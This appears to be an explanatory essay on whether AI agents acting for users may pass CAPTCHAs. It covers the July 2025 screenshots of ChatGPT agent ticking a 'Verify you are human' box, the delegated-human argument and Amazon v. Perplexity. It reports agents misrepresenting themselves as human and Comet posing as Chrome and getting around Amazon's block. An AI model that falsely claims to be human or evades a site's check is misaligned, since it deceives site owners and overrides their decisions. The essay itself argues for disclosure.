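# Should AI agents acting for real people be let through CAPTCHAs? The delegated-human argument and the case for disclosure

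## What is a CAPTCHA for, and what changes when an AI agent acts for a real person?

A CAPTCHA is an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for computer programs. Websites place one in front of a sign-up form, a login page or a checkout to keep programs out. The best-known versions ask the visitor to type a distorted word or pick the right pictures from a grid. CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", a reference to Alan Turing's 1950 thought experiment about telling machines from people. Many newer tests show the visitor no puzzle. The wider term "human check" covers any test that a site uses to admit people and stop automated visitors.

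AI companies now sell agents that fill in forms, compare prices and prepare bookings on websites for their customers. These agents are programs, so a CAPTCHA is meant to stop them. But they act for real people, often doing things the site's owner would have welcomed if those people had done them directly. Some people argue that sites should let these agents through because they do none of the harm that CAPTCHAs exist to prevent. Others reply that a site owner who asks whether a visitor is automated deserves a true answer, whatever the visitor's purpose.

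### A ticked box in July 2025

Shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a web browser, a Reddit user called logkn posted two screenshots of it passing a "Verify you are human" check. Ars Technica reported on them on 28 July 2025. The check was supplied by Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic and security for websites. According to Futurism, the agent was using what appeared to be a link-conversion site and narrating its steps for the user. It wrote that it had inserted the link and would now click the verification box. The second screenshot showed that it had passed the check and was moving on to the "Convert" button.

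The only evidence for all of this is one user's screenshots. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), records no independent verification and no harm. The columnist Shelly Palmer, in *Is ChatGPT Agent really fooling CAPTCHAs?*, also found no confirmation, and the monitor's machine-written summary of his column adds that attempts to reproduce the behaviour failed. PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'*, whose title quotes the agent's explanation of the click, relays a reply from someone whose own agent refused to do a CAPTCHA. Another person had tried to get an AI to create a server on the chat platform Discord, and Discord banned them.

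So the screenshots are weak evidence about what agents can do in general. They are still a good example of the dispute because so little was at stake. The agent was converting a link for a user who could read each step, and while doing so it ticked a box with a label that wasn't true of the agent.

### How the tests tell people from programs

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, formally define a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass but current computer programs cannot. The search engine AltaVista had already used distorted characters to stop programs from registering web pages automatically.

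Under their exact definition, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β, and if any program that passes with probability greater than η could be used to solve a hard problem in artificial intelligence. The "public" in the name means that the test's code is open, so an attacker may know everything about how it works except the random choices behind a particular puzzle.

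The gap between people's and programs' pass rates can start small, because setting several puzzles widens it. Suppose people pass a puzzle 90% of the time and the best program passes 10% of the time. If a site sets three puzzles and admits whoever solves at least two, people get in about 97% of the time and the program just under 3%. If a program does as well as people, however, adding puzzles won't help the site tell them apart.

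Von Ahn and colleagues knew that the gap between humans and programs might close. They defined a problem as "hard" if no current program could solve it and researchers agreed that a solution was hard to find, and they noted that many in the field expected all such problems to be solved eventually. They welcomed the prospect, because anyone who broke a CAPTCHA would also have solved a useful problem in AI.

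Much of this has since happened. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how generative models broke the text puzzles and deep learning defeated the image puzzles. In response, Google and Cloudflare built reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile, which score the visitor's behaviour instead of setting a puzzle. According to the paper, the tasks in a modern check are easy for both people and AI, and the system looks for anomalies in how the visitor does them.

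Sites now use a mixture of methods, including puzzles. OpenAI's *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT* tells users that the product's game-like puzzles help reduce bot activity and spam. With a checkbox, the click itself proves almost nothing, so the decision depends on signals around it, such as how the mouse moved toward the box. Turnstile and reCAPTCHA v3 can run invisibly, so the visitor does nothing and may never know a check took place.

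Sites have rather little information for such scoring. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) lists the network address from which a request comes, any login credentials, and the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser software. Cloudflare calls this information inherently imprecise, since the site does not control the visitor's machine. People can also trigger puzzles for reasons unrelated to whether they are human. OpenAI, for example, advises users who see puzzles constantly to check whether they are on a VPN, a service that hides their network address, or have an unusual browser extension installed.

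### What site owners want to prevent

Site owners adopted these tests because programs were causing them trouble. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Von Ahn and colleagues begin their list of uses for the tests with this poll, then cover programs that signed up for thousands of free email accounts a minute, email spam, and programs that guess passwords by trying one after another.

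Four abuses matter most for the question of AI agents. Spam is unwanted bulk messaging or posting, often from thousands of accounts opened by a program. Scalping is buying scarce tickets or goods to resell them at a higher price. Scraping is automatically copying a site's content or data. Account fraud includes creating fake accounts and account takeover, in which someone uses another person's account with a stolen password or logged-in session.

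Each of these would be wrong even if a person did it. Site owners care about what a visitor does, and usually how many times, but a server receives only requests, which don't show what the visitor intends. For a long time, it was easier to find out whether the visitor was a person. People are slow and get bored, so admitting only people also limited volume. Being human therefore served as a proxy for being unlikely to abuse the service.

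Whether a visitor is human has always been a rough guide to whether a site wants that visitor. Most site owners want search engines to index their pages, which is done by programs called crawlers, while a CAPTCHA won't stop a person who buys up concert tickets by hand to resell them. As Cloudflare puts it, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes agents as "guilty by association" because they are automated. Anti-abuse systems put great effort into spotting automation because it so often accompanies abuse.

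Both companies sell human checks, Google also builds agents, and each stands to gain if sites start vetting agents instead of blocking them outright. But they also see an enormous amount of traffic, and their account of why site owners use the checks fits what von Ahn and colleagues wrote long before companies sold AI agents.

Some site owners object to automation itself, as well as to the abuse it makes possible. Cloudflare says servers try to tell visitors apart to prevent data extraction, ad fraud and fake accounts, but also "to stop automated actions being taken on a user's behalf", which is what an AI agent does. It adds that a site funded by advertising needs some confidence that people see its ads. An agent that commits no abuse may therefore still be unwelcome to these owners. Yet in the same article Cloudflare sees "no meaningful difference" between an assistant that books concert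 tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them by hand. Much of the dispute is about the difference between what some site owners want and what Cloudflare thinks they should care about.

### Agents with a person behind them

A delegated agent is an AI agent that carries out a task a particular person, called its principal, has given it, within that person's permissions. A crawler that gathers pages to train a language model has no principal in this sense, because no particular person asked for the page and is waiting for the result.

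Delegated agents come in two main forms, which look very different from a website's side. One runs on the provider's computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote machine with its own cookies and logged-in sessions, which cannot use the accounts already open on the user's device. When a task needs a login, the agent pauses and the user types the password into a secure form that the model cannot read. By default, the agent asks permission before it visits a new website, and OpenAI designed it to ask again before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. Between these pauses, it can keep working after the user has closed the laptop.

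The other form works inside the principal's own browser. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* explains how Codex, the company's coding agent, can act in the user's Chrome browser on sites where the user is already logged in, such as Gmail or LinkedIn. Anthropic offers a similar extension for its model Claude, which clicks buttons, types text and takes screenshots in the browser while the user watches from a side panel. In slides from July 2025, Google said that most agents ran in the cloud at that time and that it expected in-browser agents soon.

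A cloud agent's request reaches the site from the provider's machines, without the cookies stored in the principal's own browser. The request can also identify its operator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that the cloud browser signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that lets a site verify who operates an automated visitor. An agent in the principal's browser sends its requests from the principal's computer and under the principal's login, so the site has much less evidence to distinguish its clicks from the principal's. A human check is therefore most likely to stop the agent that is easiest to recognise, including one that has openly identified itself. OpenAI gives its users a similar warning that a site may block the cloud browser even though it works normally in their own.

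### Whether an agent can pass, and whether it may

Current models can pass many human checks, but it would be too much to say that they can pass all of them. Xu and colleagues treat it as settled that text and image puzzles have been defeated. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, September 2026) quotes an account of a transcript that Anthropic published in a security report. In the transcript, one of Anthropic's most powerful Claude models, so capable that the company restricts access to it, had to find the shape that did not match the others. It went back and forth over the same images until the challenge expired. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports the same finding. This is a single transcript, and a model's trouble with one puzzle is weak evidence about the next puzzle or the next model, but it does count against any claim that the puzzles have stopped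 working altogether.

An agent stopping at a CAPTCHA is poor evidence that its model can't solve it, because the provider may choose to leave the check to the user even when the model could pass it alone. In July 2026, OpenAI told users of its cloud browser that a task might stop if a website presented a CAPTCHA, and the reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* had to step in to log in to a site that had one.

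A visitor's ability to access a page also doesn't determine whether the site owner permits it. In 2003, an owner who did not want search engines to index a page could add a tag that amounted, in von Ahn and colleagues' words, to "no bots, please". The tag did not block crawlers from the large search companies, but they generally stayed out because the owner had asked them to. Conversely, a colour-blind person may fail a test that depends on telling colours apart, even though the site owner did not mean to exclude that person.

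For most visitors, though, the test used to answer both questions at once. Programs could not pass and were not supposed to, so few site owners needed a written policy on harmless programs that got through. OpenAI says each website decides whether to let its cloud browser in. If the July 2025 screenshots are genuine, they show that an agent got past one check on one site, but not whether the site's owner welcomed programs acting for a user. Nobody seems to have asked the owner.

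## What does the delegated-human argument claim?

People who make the delegated-human argument want site owners to let an AI agent through a human check when a real person has sent it. Few of them set out their reasoning in full, but it runs roughly like this:

1. A particular person wants to do something on a site, and the site's owner would let that person do it.
2. The agent does that task for the person and stays within the person's own permissions.
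3. When both of these are true, the owner has no good reason to turn the agent away.
4. An owner with no good reason to turn a visitor away should let the visitor in.
5. So the owner should let the agent in.

Some owners would reject step 4 because they think a private site may turn away anyone it chooses. Most of the disagreement is about step 3, which people defend in three ways. In the purpose version, the check exists to stop certain abuses, and this agent commits none of them. In the entitlement version, a person who may use the site may also send a delegate. In the tool version, there is no delegate, because the agent is only software the person uses, like a browser.

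The versions of the argument are easy to confuse but fail under different conditions, so it helps to test each on the same example. Suppose Ana wants a table for four on Friday evening and asks an agent to book it while she is in a meeting. The restaurant takes bookings through a web page with a "Verify you are human" box. It has a free table, Ana will turn up and pay, and the owner would be glad to have her.

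### The purpose version

Suppose the owner added the box after somebody used a program to book every Friday table and then sold the reservations. As a side effect, the box also stops Ana's agent, which is trying to book one table for a person who will use it.

In *Forcing People to Prove They Are Robots*, Lane (2026) makes this kind of case about APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. He criticizes companies that advertise themselves to AI agents and then put a CAPTCHA on the sign-up form. In his view, "Is this a human?" always stood in for "Is this accountable?", and it is now a bad substitute because it keeps out a developer who works through Claude but lets in anyone willing to pay for a CAPTCHA-solving service. Lane would rather ask whose agent it is, what that person agreed to, and how much the agent may spend. He would also have companies do most of their checking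 after sign-up. A new account would start with a low quota and a hard spending cap, and the company would review the account's behavior before raising either.

Lane's advice is for the people who own the sign-up form, and he does not conclude that an agent may get past the CAPTCHA in the meantime. He treats a CAPTCHA on the form as a policy that prohibits agents, regardless of what the company writes on its homepage. He does not object to companies that don't want agents and say so.

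The purpose version depends on what the owner is trying to prevent and whether the agent does it. The agent's provider may know a good deal about how its agent behaves, but it usually has to guess at the owner's aims, because the CAPTCHA looks the same whatever they are. The restaurant owner may want to stop resellers, to make sure diners read the note about the deposit before they book, or to deter people who hold tables at four restaurants and choose between them at the last minute.

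### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers disagree about whether a rule's purpose can override its wording. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases in which "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the word applies. He thought a sensible judge would consider the rule's social aims when deciding. He was scathing about judges who pick a few features of a standard case and treat them as the test for every other case.

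The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. Fuller (1958) argued in *Positivism and fidelity to law* that people interpret a rule by looking for the purpose of the whole provision, not the meanings of single words. His example was a military truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is certainly a vehicle in ordinary speech. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller deliberately chose a case from the supposed core to show that even there, nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for.

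If the restaurant's page said "no bots", Ana's agent would be in much the same position as the truck. The agent is a program, so the plain wording covers it, but the owner's reason for the rule doesn't seem to. Fuller's approach favours letting it in. On Hart's approach, the agent probably falls within the core of the rule's meaning, and an owner who dislikes that result should change the rule.

Vaguer wording leaves more room for argument. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent* describes Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser shops for its users. According to the article, Amazon's terms prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar extraction tools". A program that buys one box of detergent is clearly a borderline case under those terms.

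Most legal theorists seem to have sided with Hart. Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, saw "what looks like a strong consensus" for him, though this is one scholar's impression in a blog post. The purpose version can still hold if Hart is right, because someone can agree with him that "no vehicles" covers the truck and still think the council should make an exception for it.

The example is less helpful to the agent on who decides what the rule means. Hart and Fuller disagreed about how a judge should read the rule, but neither left that decision to the driver. In Fuller's original passage, other citizens oppose the memorial because they find it ugly, and they cite the no-vehicles rule in support. An official can therefore hear both sides, and nobody drives the truck in without asking because they assume a judge would agree.

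A website has no judge to decide whether a visitor may enter. If Ana's agent applies the purpose version to itself, the party that wants access decides its own case, in a few seconds and without hearing from the owner. Schauer also points out that a rule's purpose in Fuller's sense is the one a reasonable person would see it as serving, which can differ from what the drafters intended. There is a good case for reading statutes that way, since a legislature has many members with many motives. But a restaurant owner is one person who can be phoned, and her actual wishes should count for more than a stranger's reconstruction of them.

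Like the citizens who disliked the memorial, a site owner may talk about bots and fraud when her real worry is that agents skip the adverts. A purposive reading is useful for exposing this mismatch, and it gives Ana or a regulator an argument to put to the owner. But only the owner, or a court or legislature that can overrule her, can make the exception.

### The entitlement version

Restaurants take bookings from secretaries, hotel concierges and relatives, and people don't generally consider this cheating. If Ana may ask a colleague to book her table, it seems at first that she should also be allowed to ask a program.

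Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, develop this thought into what they call the delegation principle. It holds that a user entitled to a service should be free to use it through a properly authenticated agent, with a "strong presumption" against blocking that agent. The presumption can be overridden, and elsewhere in the paper they accept restrictions that are proportionate to concrete risks. Their central claim is that the agent needs no entitlement of its own, because the user is exercising hers through it. Five of the six authors work at universities, and the sixth works at Imbue, an AI company.

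They compare the agent to a surrogate decision-maker in medicine. A surrogate speaks with the authority of a patient who can't speak for herself, so a doctor who shuts the surrogate out blocks the patient from exercising that authority. Surrogates exist because the patient can't act, or can act only with great difficulty, and would otherwise have no say. The comparison fits a blind person who depends on an agent to use a page that her other software can't read. It fits Ana less well, because she can book the table herself after her meeting if the restaurant turns her agent away.

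Pattison and colleagues also draw on agency law, the common law about people who act for others. Under it, an agent owes the principal loyalty, care and obedience, and the law defines when the agent exceeds its authority. For example, they argue that an AI agent that collects training data for its provider while running a user's errand goes beyond what the user delegated and does wrong. Agency law therefore makes step 2 of the argument more specific. It helps less with step 3, because the agent owes these duties to Ana, and the restaurant could refuse to deal with her secretary without anyone breaching them.

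Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, made a bolder claim after Amazon sued. The Decoder quotes him as saying: "Agents should have all the same rights and responsibilities as real human users." This gives the right to the agent, whereas Pattison and colleagues leave it with the user. Srinivas was defending his company's product and may not have meant to draw that distinction. But his claim also covers responsibilities, and a human customer is responsible for keeping to the terms she accepted. He added that monitoring this is not Amazon's job but, at least in that report, did not say whose job it is.

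### May you lend your account to a program?

Many permissions do not pass from one person to another. A gym member can't send her brother in her place, and she loses no right of her own when the gym refuses him. Websites have similar rules. Pattison and colleagues themselves list "no credential sharing" among the clauses in sites' terms. If a site may forbid Ana to lend her account to another person, it seems it may also forbid her to lend it to a program.

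Pattison and colleagues reply that sites have an obvious reason to forbid lending to humans, since the borrower may get something he would otherwise have had to pay for. They argue that an AI agent gets no private benefit from what it fetches for its user and would never have become a paying customer, so the site loses no sale.

This seems right about the program, but the company that runs it may well benefit. In an October letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity's terms and privacy notice give it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories from customers who visit Amazon's store. This is one side's account in a legal dispute, and a right to collect data doesn't prove that anyone has collected it. Perplexity denies that Comet scrapes Amazon or trains on its data. Still, shopping histories are valuable, and a provider that kept them would get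 a private benefit from access that Amazon gave to its customer.

The delegation principle doesn't protect an agent that also serves its provider, because that agent has exceeded the authority its user gave it. This reasoning works when the user never agreed to the data collection. If she clicked through terms that allow it, the provider can say she authorized it, and the line Pattison and colleagues draw becomes much harder to apply. The site also can't see what data the provider keeps.

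The claim about lost sales has a further problem. Pattison and colleagues report later in the same paper that publishers now sell AI companies access to their pages so that chatbots can answer users' questions from them. Where that market exists, the provider is a possible customer, even though the program isn't. A provider whose agent reads articles through a subscriber's login may be getting for free what it would otherwise have to license.

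Site owners also have reasons besides lost sales to forbid lending. A flat subscription is priced for roughly one person's use. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query can produce 20 times as much traffic as a human user. The figure is secondhand and the platforms have an interest in the matter, but even a much smaller multiple would make the flat price too low. Other accounts depend on something the site has checked about the holder, such as age or a professional licence.

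The reply removes one reason for treating an agent like a human borrower, but several others remain. The entitlement version is most convincing when access is free, the task is small and the provider keeps nothing for itself. Booking a table at a restaurant open to everyone comes close to meeting these conditions, far closer than using a paid database does.

### The tool version

If Ana books a table and her browser fills in her name and telephone number, we would still say that she booked it, with some help from software. In the tool version of the argument, an AI agent is more help of the same kind.

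Engineers have long thought about the web this way, and technical standards call a browser a "user agent". *The Internet is for End Users* (Nottingham, 2020), which sets out the Internet Architecture Board's position, explains that the browser stands between the person and the site. It displays the site's content and runs the site's code in a confined space, so that the person doesn't have to trust every site with everything on her computer. The board wants the Internet Engineering Task Force to favour end users when their interests conflict with other parties' interests, and it recognises that a user may be at the keyboard or represented by software.

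This is advice to people who write internet standards, and it leaves open whom a restaurant must serve. It also doesn't settle conflicts between end users, who include the other people who wanted that Friday table.

Eric Rescorla, who used to work at the browser maker Mozilla, applies the tradition to AI in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*. People already block adverts, translate pages and have screen readers speak them aloud without asking the site first. To Rescorla, an agent that ranks a shop's products by the customer's preferences and ignores the sponsored ones is another browser feature of this sort. He argues that if a shop could ban the agent through its terms of use, it could ban ad blockers in the same way. Pattison and colleagues make a similar point alongside their delegation principle. They argue that a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser a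 person picks, and that the agent is in effect the browser she has picked.

Ben Werdmuller, in *Fighting bots is fighting humans*, agrees that an agent fetching a page to answer someone's question is acting for a human, but is less sure that this makes it a browser ("Maybe?"). If it does, he thinks sites should let it through, but he objects to agents that don't always disclose what they are. *On Robots and Text* rejects the comparison, arguing that ad blockers and screen readers change how a page appears, but there is still a standard for displaying it, whereas Perplexity reinterprets the text. When the writer asked Perplexity for a full paragraph from a recent article, it ran two separate sections together.

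That complaint concerns a service that answers questions, and a booking agent has less text to distort. But a booking agent also makes choices that a browser does not. If the half past seven table has gone, Ana's agent may have to decide whether nine o'clock will do. Pattison and colleagues argue that rules written for older bots don't fit agents, because agents choose among options and weigh trade-offs. That makes it awkward for them to call the agent a browser, which does neither and owes nobody loyalty. The more judgement an agent exercises, the more it resembles the secretary, and the more natural it is for the restaurant to ask who is calling.

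Rescorla also acknowledges that the basic design doesn't prevent the provider from instructing the browser to do things unrelated to anything the user asked for. In most products, the model runs on the provider's servers, and the provider can also update the browser remotely. So a request from Ana's computer, under her login, doesn't prove that she is directing it.

### Why being let in is different from claiming to be human

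Step 5 of the argument is about what the site owner should do. To justify ticking the CAPTCHA box, an agent must also show that it may enter without the owner's agreement and that it may call itself human to do so. Similarly, a nightclub is probably making a mistake if it turns away a forty-year-old because she left her passport at home, but she still may not use her sister's passport to get in.

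The purpose version makes it easy to confuse an exception to a rule with permission to make a false statement. A court can find an exception to "No vehicles" because it is a prohibition, whereas "I am human" describes the visitor. The patriots can ask the council to exempt their truck, but a plaque saying that it isn't a truck would be false even if the council agreed.

A defender might reply that "human" beside a checkbox only means "not here to cause trouble". Schauer reports that Fuller thought similarly about the truck and doubted that it even counted as a vehicle under that rule. An owner could adopt this meaning by printing it beside the box. Until she does, she will probably read "human" in its ordinary sense and act on that reading.

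The entitlement version gives no more support for ticking the box. If Ana's secretary calls the restaurant and the manager asks if he is speaking to Ana, the honest answer is "No, I'm booking for her." Permission to book for Ana doesn't include permission to impersonate her. Medical surrogates don't pretend to be the patient either. Pattison and colleagues pair their delegation principle with a requirement that agents identify themselves, so on their own view the agent should not tick the box.

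The tool version comes closest to justifying it, because if the agent is only Ana's software, then the visitor is Ana, who is human. Rescorla seems relaxed about this. He allows that an agent may claim to be human in places such as CAPTCHAs, and says that acting as a user would is "the whole point of agentic browsing". He also shows that browsers have sent misleading names for years. Chrome's user-agent string mentions Mozilla and Safari, and the smaller browser Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's string as its own, because many sites use the string to disable features for unexpected browsers.

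That is a fair defence of a browser that gives an inaccurate name to get a working page. But a user-agent string concerns which program Ana is using, while the owner put up the box to find out whether a person is operating the page. Ana is in a meeting, so the answer is no, even though she is human. She can change the answer to yes by coming back and ticking the box herself, as some agents already ask their users to do. Even then, the owner may wrongly assume she filled in the rest of the form.

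## What did the courts decide in Amazon v. Perplexity?

Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's Comet browser tested something close to the tool version of the argument. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that when a customer has Comet's agent shop for her, the customer, not Perplexity, probably "accesses" Amazon's computers under the main US anti-hacking law. The court considered only Perplexity's liability under two statutes, and Amazon may still turn the agent away. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* makes the ruling sound broader by calling it the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

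### How the dispute began

Kaba (2025), one of Amazon's lawyers, gives the company's account in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter he sent Perplexity on 31 October 2025. He writes that in November 2024 a Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. He says Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

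In early August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent operating in its store, this time under customers' own logins. Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon wanted Perplexity to identify the agent in the user-agent string, which would also have let Amazon recognise and block it. Perplexity refused. Amazon then found another way to block the agent, and Kaba says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block.

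Kaba gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on 3 November to agree to identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Amazon sued on 4 November, the day after the deadline, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Some press accounts misdate the lawsuit. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, for example, puts it in March 2026, when Amazon won its injunction.

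### Access and authorization

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 criminal law against hacking that also lets victims sue, and under a similar California statute. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond what its authorization covered, obtained information that way, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

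The case depends on the first part of that list, specifically whether Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers at all and, if so, whether it had authorization. Courts had paid little attention to the access question. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for a Harvard law journal, notes that the parties to earlier cases nearly always fought about authorization, because nobody doubted who had used the computer.

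The Supreme Court's main decision on authorization under the CFAA is Van Buren v. United States (2021). A police sergeant had looked up a licence plate for money, against his department's policy. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to search the database and the policy limited only his reasons for searching it. It compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. The Court warned that if breaking a rule about purpose violated the CFAA, the law would criminalize very ordinary computer use.

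Amazon relied on a Ninth Circuit case, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). Power ran a rival social media platform and accessed Facebook users' accounts with their permission. It continued after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it. The court held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

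Comet's case is clearly similar, and on 9 March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco followed Power Ventures. She accepted that Comet's agent, which the courts call the Assistant, had customers' permission to enter their accounts, but held that this was not enough once Amazon had refused permission. Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026) reports that her preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues, barred Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of the store.

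On this approach, Perplexity is a separate visitor, like a friend whom the customer sends to the shop, and the shop can refuse the friend. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, a guest post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, recalls that he had called the order "a shockingly poor effort" because, in his view, the judge had ignored what was new about the case, which was software acting on a customer's instructions. By 17 March, two Ninth Circuit judges had suspended the order while Perplexity appealed (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

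### Why the appeals court disagreed

At the hearing in June, according to a report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. He suggested one in which the customer gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address at the checkout. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Amazon answered that Perplexity should be responsible for what the Assistant does in the store because Perplexity's servers direct how the Assistant navigates it.

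The judges looked closely at how Comet works. It runs on the customer's own computer. When she asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Her browser itself exchanges data with Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that, on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

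The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, took "whoever" to mean a person. He reasoned that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.

This alone does not clear Perplexity, because the definition of "whoever" that Smith cites includes corporations. If the Assistant is a tool, its user could be the customer, who chooses the task, or Perplexity, whose servers work out the steps.

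The court treated the customer, rather than Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon's computers because of how the data travels. It followed Van Buren in taking "access" to mean entering a computer system, and held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's system merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The decision therefore depended more on the network connection than on the opinion's most quotable line, about tools and persons.

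It also explains how the court avoided following Power Ventures without overruling it. Smith observed that the judges in that case had assumed Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analyzed whether that access was authorized. He compared the Assistant with a browser extension in a later case, Meta v. BrandTotal, that passively collected data Meta had already sent to its users. The Assistant plainly does more than that, but in both cases the software maker's servers had no direct contact with the site's.

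The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule matters in this civil suit because the same words define the crime. Smith thought Amazon's reading would stretch the CFAA far beyond hacking and could expose customers to prosecution for conspiracy, or for aiding and abetting, merely for asking an agent to shop. He doubted that Congress intended this.

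If the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, a future claim would name her. In his comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether their access was authorized, because its answer on who accessed Amazon was enough to resolve the injunction. Users would have a respectable defence under Van Buren, since a customer with a valid password who uses forbidden software looks more like the sergeant in that case, who violated his department's policy, than like someone who broke into a computer system.

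The ruling on the California statute seems less secure. That statute also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, which arguably describes a company whose servers direct the browser step by step. The court accepted that "access" may have a broader meaning under California law but held that the customer was still the person responsible for it.

### What the ruling left undecided

The Ninth Circuit was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it had to consider whether Amazon was likely to win, whether Amazon would suffer harm that money could not repair, which side an order would hurt more, and what served the public interest. Smith found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. He reasoned that customers who had a worse time shopping through the Assistant would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. He also thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back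 a new technology. Different evidence at a trial could still lead to a different result.

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. He limited the decision to the meaning of "access" on the record before him and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. He added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

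That footnote could matter a lot in practice. Ropes & Gray points to the case of hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that scraping publicly available data did not count as access "without authorization" under the CFAA, so hiQ appeared to have won. But the trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

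Amazon may find a contract claim against Perplexity harder to make. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to the users who deploy them, not to companies like Perplexity, so Amazon can most easily enforce them against its own customers. Amazon's terms let it close those customers' accounts, but few shops would want to enforce their rules that way, and Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had done so to anyone for using the Assistant.

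The court also did not hold that an agent may hide what it is or tick "I am human." Comet's use of Chrome's name would be most relevant to authorization, which the Ninth Circuit did not reach because it found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon. Kaba's letter quotes a line from Power Ventures that "technological gamesmanship" does not excuse a company after it has lost permission. A court that found Perplexity had accessed Amazon would have to decide whether that line applied to Comet.

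### What has happened since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider on 18 August. Konnath (2026), in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, reports that Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" and argued that the three judges had made a mistake. The court rejected the request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

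On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit by telling the judges something that its own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how Comet connects to Amazon, it bears on the fact on which the August ruling depends.

The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, a new assistant from Meta. It showed Muse's users a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Smith's footnote preserved Amazon's power to do this. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that Amazon complains only about Meta's behaviour but invokes an agreement that binds the shopper.

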